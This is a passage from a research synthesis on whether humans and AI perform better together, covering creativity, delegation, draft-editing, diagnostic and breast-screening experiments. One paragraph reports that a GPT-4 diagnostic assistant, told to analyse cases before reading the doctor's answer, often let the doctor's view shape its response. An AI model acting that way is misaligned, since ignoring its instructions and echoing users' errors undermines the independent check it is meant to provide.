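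Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who used AI and 20% for random guessing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may have encouraged people to be satisfied with whatever they had, or that people know an idea less well when AI helped produce it. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average because the whole batch was better. But the result matters for human review because choosing among proposals is a large part of a reviewer's job, and people seem to have done it slightly worse when AI helped produce the proposals.

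Researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones when they worked without AI, but the two groups' proposals were about equally technical when they used it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues count this as a benefit because it breaks down barriers between departments, though it could equally be a mild case of the convergence that Holzner and colleagues describe. The quality gap between each participant's best and worst ideas did not shrink, but that gap compares ideas within one person's list, so it doesn't show whether different people submitted similar ideas.

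### Advertisements made with an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 online workers with either another person or an AI agent and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It could chat, edit text and choose images on the shared screen, and generate images with DALL-E 3. Only the person could submit an advertisement.

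People working with the AI submitted 50% more advertisements each than people working with another person. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Their advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 advertisements from the two groups on the social network X, where they drew 4.9 million views. The groups did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report.

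A person working with an AI made 1.5 times as many advertisements as each member of a human pair, but only three quarters as many as the whole pair. One person working alone might have made just as many as the person with an AI, because they would not have had to agree everything with a colleague. The experiment had no human-alone or AI-alone condition, so it cannot measure augmentation or synergy. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they cannot isolate what the AI added to one person's work.

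Ju and Aral's results show how an overall score can hide AI's strengths and weaknesses on different tasks. The AI was good at text and poor at judging pictures. Better text was associated with slightly more clicks, but the overall effect on clicks was zero. Ju and Aral suggest giving AI the tasks it does well and leaving image selection to people. Participants who handed over more of the writing had better text and less varied advertisements, but they chose how much to hand over, so other differences between participants may explain this.

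### Would stronger models change the result?

All of this evidence comes from models that are old by late 2026. Procter & Gamble's staff used GPT-4 and Ju and Aral's participants used GPT-4o, both far behind the models that now run *AutoAnalysis*. The synthesis lags because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers. The Procter & Gamble experiment, for example, took place in mid-2024 but did not appear in a journal until 2026.

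The simplest prediction is that stronger models will increase augmentation and make synergy harder to achieve. In the invented benefits office, the software gets 79 of 100 claims right. Caseworkers who review its answers correct 4 of its 21 errors but spoil 7 of its 79 correct answers, so they score 76. If a new version got 95 right and the caseworkers corrected and spoiled the same proportions, they would score about 87.5. Their gain over unaided staff would grow from 6 points to 17.5, and their loss against the software alone would grow from 3 points to 7.5. To match the new software, they would have to spoil no more than about 1% of its correct answers.

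This prediction assumes that people do not change their behaviour. They might override a better system less often, which would shrink the loss but leave them with less to contribute. The moderator results from both syntheses support the first half of the prediction, since people gained most where the AI alone outperformed them.

Holzner and colleagues found that GPT-4 was the stronger model on its own, outscoring people by 0.50 on creativity. Yet people who worked with AI gained 0.59 with GPT-3.5 and a statistically insignificant 0.09 with GPT-4. Taken at face value, the better model helped people less.

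The contradiction is much weaker than it looks because a single study supplies 6 of the 21 effect sizes for people working with AI. That study tested laypeople using GPT-3.5. Only one other effect comes from laypeople, and only one or two others come from GPT-3.5. The comparison between the two models therefore largely compares one study with the rest, and the difference could come from that study's participants or tasks. Holzner and colleagues expect average AI performance to shift as researchers test newer models.

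The specific strengths and weaknesses found in these experiments are likely to become outdated fastest. Ju and Aral say that AI will probably get better at choosing and designing images, and that the results may change as it does. An organisation that copied their division of tasks in late 2026 could be giving people work that AI already does better. The general advice to divide work by strength would still apply, but organisations would have to keep measuring what people and AI each do better.

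The loss of diversity may last longer because it arises partly from many people consulting the same system. A more capable system could make their work just as similar. The evidence is thin either way, since it comes from four studies and Ju and Aral's experiment. All of them used models from 2024 or earlier, except one study that compared many models.

*AutoAnalysis* could eventually settle the question about stronger models, but only if more experiments score the AI alone. About one in eight experiments in its collection did so, and new experiments without that condition will make the estimate of augmentation more precise but add no evidence on synergy.

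## Experiments that change how human and AI work together

The two syntheses show which features of an experiment are associated with better results, but not whether a particular team would do better if it worked differently. Experimenters can test that by giving similar people the same task under different arrangements. To detect synergy, they also have to score the AI alone, which few of the experiments in the 2026 collection did.

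### Letting the AI keep the cases it is surer of

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 196 participants in which an AI model divided images between itself and a person. The model classified an image itself when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for the person, and gave the rest to the person. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people working alone classified 67% of images correctly, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 84%.

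The images the AI kept count equally towards its solo score and the combined score, so the whole gain over the AI must come from the images it passed on. If it passed on a share *q*, then

84% − 75% = *q* × (people's accuracy − the AI's accuracy on those images).

People were 8 points less accurate than the AI overall, but on the images they received they beat it by 36 points if *q* was a quarter and by 18 if *q* was a half. Either way, the AI identified a sizeable set of images on which people did much better. If the two partners' errors were independent, always picking a partner who was right, when there was one, would have given about 92% accuracy (1 − 0.33 × 0.25), so the arrangement captured roughly half of the possible gain over the AI alone.

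*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on how people and AI agents work together, notes that performance and satisfaction rose whether or not participants knew that the AI had chosen their cases. Hemmer and colleagues attribute both gains to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do the task. That explanation is less certain than the scores. Someone who mostly receives images they can classify will probably score higher and feel more capable, so the self-efficacy could be a result of the better score.

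Nobody reviews the images the AI keeps, so this arrangement is not a human checkpoint. A benefits office that copied it would pay or refuse many claims without any caseworker looking at them.

### How a system learns which cases to hand over

To divide the work well, a system has to estimate how likely each partner is to be right on a given case. Training therefore needs past cases, the correct answer to each, and the answer a person gave without help. The system learns to classify from the cases and correct answers, and attaches a probability to each answer. It also learns to predict what the person would say, using the cases and the person's past answers.

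For a new case *x*, call the AI's chance of being right a(*x*) and the person's chance h(*x*). The system hands the case over when h(*x*) is larger than a(*x*). If the estimates are correct, the combination's accuracy is

the average over all cases of max(h(*x*), a(*x*)).

This is at least as high as the accuracy of the better partner, max(average h, average a), and it is strictly higher whenever each partner is better than the other on some cases.

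Suppose that the invented benefits office's 100 claims include 20 from people with unusual work histories.

| Claims | Number | Caseworkers right | Software right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 55 | 68 |
| Unusual | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 79 |

If the software decides the ordinary claims and the caseworkers decide the unusual ones, the office gets 68 + 15 = 83 right, 4 more than the software alone. The caseworkers also handle only a fifth of the claims. Because nobody has to choose between two answers, nobody can replace a correct answer from the software with a wrong one on an ordinary claim.

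A simpler system could hand over every case on which the AI is unsure, without predicting how well the person would do. In this office the result would be the same, because the software is least accurate on the unusual claims. But if the caseworkers were right on only 8 of those 20 claims, handing them over would lower the office's total to 76. Cases that are hard for the AI, such as a scan of a crumpled form, are often hard for people too, and the AI's uncertainty doesn't show which cases a person would help with.

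Making the extra estimate requires people to answer many past cases unaided. It also requires the correct answers to those cases, which a benefits office may never learn. The estimate can go out of date when staff change, and a model trained on the average caseworker may send the wrong claims to a particular caseworker. Before Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, the evidence for such systems came from simulations in which the human answers were synthetic or took no account of the case. Simulated people of this kind don't get tired or react to being handed one difficult case after another, so the test with real participants was an important step.

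### When people choose what to delegate

*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* compares two arrangements on an image task, one where people can delegate images to the AI and one where the AI can delegate images to people. People did better when they could delegate than when they worked alone, but they still did not beat the AI alone. Performance was best when the AI passed people the images it was uncertain about.

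In theory, people could have beaten every other arrangement by delegating the right images to the AI. They failed because they misjudged how difficult the images were, particularly the difficult ones. Even those who tried to delegate well did it badly.

The theory of fixed mixtures predicts roughly this pattern, because people who delegate to a better AI without knowing which cases to delegate can improve on their own accuracy but never exceed the AI's. To exceed it, the caseworkers in the benefits office would have to keep the unusual claims and delegate the ordinary ones, but they can't learn from the work itself that the software is better than they are at ordinary claims.

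*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes the same requirement, that people must assess their own ability and the AI's for the task at hand. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* cites research in which people who understood AI well delegated in line with their own assessments, though this helps only if those assessments are right.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) measured, before a work session, how comfortable participants were with delegating to AI. Those who were more comfortable ended the session much more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match) and rated their own success more highly, but graders found their work no more complete or valid. The reported statistics imply only about 20 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link with quality. Still, these participants' own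 accounts of how well the collaboration went would have been a better guide to their attitude than to their work.

### Supplying information instead of an answer

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2021) in which an AI system assessed patients for physical therapists. The therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave the system feedback on the features (the individual characteristics it bases its assessment on). The system then produced a new assessment that combined this feedback with what it had learned in training. Therapists alone were 75% accurate and the AI alone was 87% accurate, while the AI with the therapists' feedback reached 93%.

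Here the therapists improved on a more accurate system without having to choose between its answer and their own. A therapist who sees that the system has misread one feature can correct that feature, and the system still weighs all the others. If the therapists had instead had to accept or reject the whole assessment, many of their rejections might have been mistakes, because their accuracy was 75% against the system's 87%.

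In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) describe a setup in which a person makes a decision with a recommendation from one AI system, while a second searches documents for relevant facts that the recommendation missed. They point out that an explanation normally describes why a model gave its answer, but the person often needs to know what the model left out. For instance, a doctor using software that reads X-ray images may gain more from a line in the radiologist's written report than from a highlighted region of the image.

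They define the value of a fact as the improvement it makes possible in the decision:

value = (best achievable result given the recommendation and the fact) − (best achievable result given the recommendation alone).

Suppose that, out of 100 claims, the benefits software marks as eligible 10 that include an employer's letter about reduced hours, but only 4 of those 10 claimants are eligible. Someone who follows the software gets 4 of the 10 right, and someone who overrules it whenever there is such a letter gets 6 right. Pointing out the letter can therefore add up to 2 correct decisions. A payslip may predict eligibility much better, but pointing it out adds no correct decisions if the software has already used it.

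The researchers trained a language model to find such facts by first fine-tuning it on examples of the smallest set of facts that would improve each decision. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model in proportion to the value of the facts it returned. The model received no reward for facts that did not appear in the text, and the full reward for returning nothing when there was nothing to add. Without that last rule, a human reviewer would receive a list of doubts about every case.

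They tested the output in a preregistered experiment on content moderation, in interviews with a cardiologist and an internist, and in a paper-reviewing experiment where another language model made the decisions. They report that the output improved decisions by both people and AI. However, the formula measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain, and people who see a relevant fact may still give it too much or too little weight.

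### Editing an AI draft

Vaccaro and colleagues also count it as division of labour when an AI writes a draft and a person edits it, which closely resembles a human checkpoint. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) hired 72 people with experience in writing, journalism or communication. Each person summarised ten documents, either Reddit posts or British news articles. Some wrote from scratch, some edited summaries by Pegasus, a 2020 language model, and some edited human-written summaries. A separate group of 113 online workers rated the results.

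On Reddit posts, the average rating out of seven was 5.8 for people writing alone, 4.7 for the AI alone and 5.5 for people editing the AI's summaries. Editing significantly improved the AI's summaries, but people wrote better ones without seeing the AI's draft. On news articles, editing again beat the AI alone, and the difference between editing and writing from scratch was not significant (p = 0.08). With 12 writers in each group, there could still be a real difference in either direction.

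A poor draft seems to make the final summary worse, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. On Reddit posts, participants who edited human-written drafts also took longer and produced worse summaries than those who wrote from scratch. Participants did not know where their drafts came from. The human drafts were the posters' own one-line summaries, which raters found even worse than the AI's.

People also did not edit more when the draft was worse. Some rewrote nearly everything to suit their own style, and others changed little whatever the quality. One participant said the summaries "deterred me from writing my own" and that they would make only small edits. Drafts helped most where people lacked background knowledge. Half of those summarising news articles, some of which were about cricket, said they lacked this knowledge, compared with 8% of those summarising Reddit posts. This is a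 problem for anyone who relies on review to catch errors, because the people who found the drafts most useful were also the least able to check them.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

To guard against the draft's influence, some of Lai and colleagues' participants, on their own initiative, read the document and wrote a summary before looking at the one provided. Lai and colleagues suggest that future systems could offer this order as an option. They also cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, can reduce overreliance.

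Reducing overreliance isn't enough to produce synergy, because the same steps may make people reject more correct answers. In the earlier example of a 90% accurate AI, the reviewer corrected 40 errors but changed 54 correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 886 of 1,000 cases right. If having to decide first led the reviewer to correct 50 errors but change 70 correct answers, overreliance would fall, but the number of correct cases would also fall, to 880. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would report an improvement.

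Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has a clearer benefit for the experimenter, and for an office that wants to know whether its checkpoint works. It records the answer the person would have given alone, which shows whether people and software make different mistakes. It also takes more time, because the person has to work through the whole case, and much of the appeal of AI review is avoiding that work.

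Telling people where an AI fails is another way to make them more selective. In the earlier experiments with a simulated AI, this helped on birds but not significantly on the flagged hotel reviews. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* cites a study in which showing people an AI's error boundary (the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong) improved team performance, especially when they were told how simple and consistent the boundary was. A caseworker can remember that the software is unreliable for self-employed people, but it is much harder to use the knowledge that it fails on 21% of claims with no clear pattern.

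Outcome feedback remains the least tested of these changes, since no experiment in the 2024 collection varied it while keeping the task the same. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to learn the correct answers or not, with both groups reviewing the same claims using the same software. It would then score both groups on new claims without feedback, so that any gain couldn't come from remembering the answers.

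### Who leads in creative work

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 486 online participants to five groups and asked each participant for a creative new use for a car feature, such as its cameras or sensors. All the AI groups used the same model, GPT-4.1, which makes this one of the clearest tests of whether the way people work with AI matters. One group used an ordinary chatbot. In the other AI groups, participants first wrote their own idea, and the AI then rewrote it, suggested improvements, or asked questions to help them improve it. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness.

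| Group | Idea quality | Diversity of ideas | Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

The researchers measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between an idea and the other ideas in its group, using a language model's numerical representation of each text.

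People who could chat with the AI however they liked did no better than people without it. Only the rewriting version (an effect of 0.55) and the questions version (0.36) significantly improved quality over working alone, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. A company that tested only the ordinary chatbot would have concluded that GPT-4.1 didn't help with this task, and would have missed the medium-sized gain from the rewriting version.

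Rewriting, however, produced the least diverse ideas. Between participants' first and final ideas, rewriting and suggestions made ideas more alike, while questions made them less so. The researchers also coded 20 conversations from each AI group. In the rewriting group, 90% of participants accepted the AI's version without developing it further, whereas in the question group most added substantial ideas of their own. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the AI mentioned that the cameras work in low light, the person turned the idea into a system for detecting threats.

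A second experiment, with 640 new participants, repeated the comparison on a more ordinary business task, proposing a product under £40 for university students. Students rated the ideas. Questions (0.49) and rewriting (0.50) again raised quality, while suggestions and the ordinary chatbot again did not. This replicates the earlier result, although the same team ran both experiments.

The diversity results held up less well in the second experiment. The question group's ideas were again more diverse than rewritten ones, but they were less diverse than those from the ordinary chatbot and no more diverse than those from a new version in which the AI rewrote the idea in several steps. The suggestion group, whose ideas had covered a narrower range in the first experiment, did well on diversity this time.

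Maier and colleagues' data only partly support two of their claims. They say the question format preserves people's sense of ownership. It does so compared with rewriting, but in the first experiment people who used no AI felt more ownership (6.11) than those who used the question format (5.71). They also say that the better ideas from the questions and single-step rewriting led to higher purchase intent among students. Average purchase intent was higher for ideas developed with questions (2.51) than for ideas from people working without AI (2.34), but it was lower for ideas the AI had rewritten in one step (2.24).

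Neither experiment has an AI-alone condition, so the gains count only as augmentation. In the rewriting group, participants supplied an idea of at most ten words, the AI did the rest, and nearly everyone accepted the result. This group contributed the least but had the highest average quality, so GPT-4.1 working from its own ideas might have done about as well. It might also have done worse, if the participants' ideas mattered.

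Researchers have to choose a suitable AI-alone baseline. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) compares a single AI, pairs of AIs and pairs of people. The AI pairs beat both the single AI and the human pairs on creativity and novelty, whether one AI generated ideas and the other evaluated them or both did both jobs. The experiment included no human-AI pairs, but it shows that one AI answering once may be too weak a baseline for judging them. If a human partner helps mostly by criticising the draft and asking for another, a second AI might provide some of that benefit.

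### Which designs beat both partners

The designs with scores or rankings for all three conditions are few enough to list.

| Arrangement | Human alone | AI alone | Combination | Better than both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the images it is surer of (Hemmer and colleagues) | 67% | 75% | 84% | Yes |
| AI passes on images it is unsure of (*Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*) | – | – | best of the arrangements tested | Yes |
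| People choose images to delegate (same paper) | – | – | above human alone, not above AI | No |
| Therapists give the AI feedback on features (Lee and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 93% | Yes |
| People edit AI summaries of Reddit posts (Lai and colleagues) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | No |

In the successful designs, either the AI decides which cases the person gets, or the person adds information and the AI decides the case, rather than the person judging a finished answer from the AI. In two exceptions, people who identified birds and people who managed stock with a language model's help made the final decisions themselves and still did better than either people or the AI alone. In both cases, though, people already performed well without that AI.

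The evidence for handing over cases rests on two image experiments from separate papers, and neither exactly replicates the other. Lee and colleagues' result comes from a single experiment. The 2026 synthesis adds only an association between divided work and higher synergy. This evidence is too limited to predict the same 9-point gain over the AI in a new application, particularly since experimenters are more likely to publish successes.

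All of the AI systems in the table are several years old. The AI in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment got a quarter of the images wrong, and Pegasus was much weaker than later chatbots. In the 2026 synthesis, AI alone and people scored about the same on creation tasks, so the lead that Lai and colleagues' writers had over the AI has probably disappeared on many such tasks.

Whether a stronger AI removes the gain from teamwork depends on where the AI improves. Suppose the benefits office's new software gets 78 of the 80 ordinary claims and 17 of the 20 unusual ones right, for a total of 95, while the caseworkers still get 15 of the unusual ones right. If the software still hands the unusual claims to the caseworkers, the total falls to 78 + 15 = 93. A system that had re-estimated its own accuracy and the caseworkers' would keep every claim and score 95, matching the AI alone but no longer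 beating it. Reviewers who kept overriding correct answers at their old rate would still lower the score.

That is the main practical advantage of a learned handover, and it depends on the office continuing to measure. If the office keeps using the old rule, it will send 20 out of every 100 claims to the partner that is now worse at them. To detect this, it needs caseworkers to decide some claims without help, including ordinary ones the software would normally handle.

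Gains from combining humans and AI may last longer when they come from information only the human has than when they come from the human's skill. A caseworker who reads forms better than an AI will lose that advantage as the AI improves, but the forms still won't contain what a claimant told the caseworker on the telephone. The therapists' feedback in Lee and colleagues' experiment could be of either kind. If the therapists were correcting the system's misreadings, a better system would need them less, but if they knew things about the patients that were not in the system's data, even a much stronger system would benefit from their feedback.

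## Doctors working with AI: experiments, trials and screening programmes

Many of the experiments described so far used online workers. Medical researchers have run similar experiments with trained professionals, and a few medical trials are large enough to measure what happened to patients afterwards.

### Radiologists with a chest X-ray model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and estimates the probability of each of several medical conditions from the image alone. Radiologists saw the X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical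 history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Some judged the same patient in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of every judgement by its agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. These radiologists had the clinical history and the AI did not, which if anything put the AI at a disadvantage.

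The AI still had a higher AUC than 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AI's AUC was 0.85, and a statistical combination of its output with the radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88, so synergy was possible, but there was little room for it.

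Seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' agreement with the panel on average, although it moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. Readings with AI also took about 4% longer. Access to clinical history, which the AI lacked, cut the radiologists' average error by 4%. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Overall, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up work in which experience and unaided accuracy didn't predict who would gain, but having a realistic idea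 of one's own accuracy did. This fits poorly with the 2024 synthesis's hypothesis that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI.

### Why good advice did not help

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people update their beliefs. The log of the odds that a condition is present, after seeing the AI's output, is

*b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

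An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to the radiologist's own. The best-fitting estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

Radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, which explains why the gains were small but not why the advice sometimes did harm. A radiologist who moves a quarter of the way towards the right answer is still more accurate than one who doesn't move. The harm comes from a separate error. Radiologists treat the AI's reading as independent of their own, when both are based on the same image.

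Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%. The AI gives 30%. On its own, that is evidence for the condition, because it is well above the 10% base rate, and it multiplies the odds by about 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence and gives it a weight of 0.26 will go up from 50% to about 59%. But the AI's estimate was probably based on the same shadow, and it is lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist may well be right to go down instead.

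Agarwal and colleagues' data fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, though an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers also grouped the judgements by the predicted effect of the independence error. In 22.5% of cases, radiologists making this mistake would be expected to move in the wrong direction, and the AI's advice increased their average error by 0.042 (on a scale from 0 to 1). In 52.4%, they would risk overshooting, and their average error rose by 0.032. In the remaining 25.1%, they would be expected to move in the right direction without overshooting, and their average error fell by 0.095. Weighted by their shares, these effects add up to almost zero.

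The model predicts the direction of these effects correctly but underestimates their size (for example, it predicts a fall of 0.018 where the researchers observed 0.095). The team did not preregister the model, but it fit better than the alternatives they tried, including one with automation neglect alone.

The training does not seem to have been the problem. Participants learned how the AI had compared with radiologists in earlier research, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test, which is much more training than most participants in AI experiments get. But the training Agarwal and colleagues describe did not include feedback on outcomes, so the radiologists could not discover that the AI's middling probabilities were misleading them.

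The researchers then used their data to calculate who should decide each case, given the AI's probability, the price of a radiologist's time (about $10 a patient) and the cost of missing a diagnosis. For one common finding, the best policy leaves almost everything to the AI if a missed case costs less than $100. However high that cost is, the policy involves radiologists in no more than about 51% of cases, and in most of those they do better without seeing the AI's output. Even on the cases where AI advice improved radiologists' readings most reliably, the AI alone did better than the radiologist with the advice. The policy resembles the handover arrangements in the image experiments, but it usually also hides the AI's answer from the radiologist. Nobody has tested it on working radiologists, who might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the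 AI.

### Diagnosis with language models

Language models can take in the patient's history as well as images, so they have more of the doctor's information than systems that only read images. In an early trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians using a language model did significantly worse on diagnostic cases than the model alone, and suggested that the physicians lacked skill in prompting it. Starting from that result, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, listed the points of agreement and disagreement, and invited discussion.

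Seventy American physicians spent an hour on up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and then got the AI's opinion and could revise. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

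| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with both arrangements than with conventional resources, by 9.9 points with the AI first and 6.8 points with the AI second. The difference between the two arrangements was not significant. Neither beat the AI alone, so the trial is evidence of augmentation without synergy. Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 87% in their results but 90% in their abstract. Both figures are higher than any other group's score, but the AI did not differ significantly from the doctors with AI. The AI's average comes from only 30 responses, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

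The trial had no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who went on to see the AI's second opinion, so their 6.8-point gain could include some benefit from looking at the case again. The 9.9-point gain for the AI-first group compares different people, so it can't include that benefit, but it depends on the two groups being equally able.

The doctors in the second-opinion group mostly made good use of what they read. On the parts of the answer that would affect treatment (the final diagnosis and the next steps), revising raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on those parts. Writing an answer first gave no scoring advantage here, though it is supposed to protect people from relying on the AI.

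Everett and colleagues also found signs that doctors' answers influenced the AI's responses. In the second-opinion arm, doctors pasted in the case together with their own answers. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it often did not. An AI influenced in this way is more likely to repeat the doctor's mistakes instead of catching them.

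Newer studies have found gains of very different sizes. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-career physicians' accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and senior physicians' from 59% to 83%. The study had no comparison group that diagnosed the cases twice without AI, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the second look, although about 25 points would be a lot for a second look alone. A model's broad knowledge should also help most with rare diseases, which doctors remember least well.

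*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which physicians received advice on radiology cases in different formats. Physicians with advice did better overall than physicians without it. But a standard answer raised accuracy by only 5.0 points (interval −1.8 to 11.8) and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The format of the advice mattered a great deal, as it did for the car-feature ideas in the creativity experiments.

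Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, tested something close to a human checkpoint. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, wrote a complete diagnosis and treatment plan, which a practitioner then accepted, changed or rejected. Practitioners accepted 74% of the AI's proposals unchanged, modified 24% and rejected fewer than 2%. Their plans scored 33.6 and took 163 seconds, compared with 29.0 and 479 seconds for practitioners working alone. Liu and colleagues report that the combination also did better than the AI alone, which would make this a rare case of synergy at a checkpoint. The evidence is weak because it comes from ten practitioners and five cases. The cases had already been published, so they may have been in the model's training data. The scores also measured how well a plan followed the principles of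 traditional Chinese medicine, not whether patients got better.

### Reviews of many medical experiments

Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 experiments in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without AI, and could pool 23 of them. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers identify, rose from 0.66 (interval 0.58 to 0.74) without AI to 0.79 (0.71 to 0.88) with it. Specificity, the share of patients without cancer whom readers clear, rose from 0.82 (0.75 to 0.88) to 0.87 (0.82 to 0.91). With AI, readers would catch 13 more cancers per 100 patients who have cancer and raise 5 fewer false alarms per 100 patients who don't.

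Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the overall improvement as not statistically significant, because of the data they had. In these experiments the same people read the same cases twice. The natural test is of each reader's change in score, which removes the effect of a hard set of scans because it lowers both scores. That test requires the uncertainty of the differences, which only two of the studies reported. The reviewers had to estimate the two conditions separately and compare the confidence intervals, which overlap.

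Overlapping intervals do not prove that there is no difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the readers in the two conditions as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for sensitivity and 0.2 for specificity. Accounting for the pairing would normally make both smaller. The gain in sensitivity is therefore probably real, at least for experiments like these, and the "not significant" result reflects how the studies reported their data more than the effect of the AI.

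It is less clear how well these experiments represent hospital practice. The typical study had five or six readers. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies, mostly because readers might have remembered scans from the first reading. On average about half of the patients had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a screening programme. Readers who know that about half the scans show cancer may read differently from those who expect almost none to. Less experienced readers seemed to gain more from AI. Sensitivity rose from 0.62 to 0.77 among readers with under five years' experience and from 0.77 to 0.85 among those with ten or more.

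The review by Zhao and colleagues cannot test for synergy because it did not pool results for the AI alone. It also excluded studies that only compared AI with clinicians, on the grounds that such comparisons have limited clinical use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) mapped 140 studies, including 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. Of those 67, 36 also reported the AI's score alone, compared with one in eight of the generative AI experiments in *AutoAnalysis*.

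Strong and colleagues did not pool those scores, but they cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance and that full complementarity is uncommon. Both findings agree with the general syntheses. Their headline finding, that 86% of studies reported positive results, is much weaker evidence because each study chose its own outcome, and user acceptance counted as one. Only four of 26 studies about treatment decisions measured what happened to patients.

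### Breast screening: who reads which scan

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and colleagues discuss the scan if the two disagree. Nearly all of the scans are normal, and radiologists are in short supply. AI could help by finding cancers that people miss and by reducing the number of readings.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, and AI software determined whether a second did too. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

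Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The detection and workload figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026).

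| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

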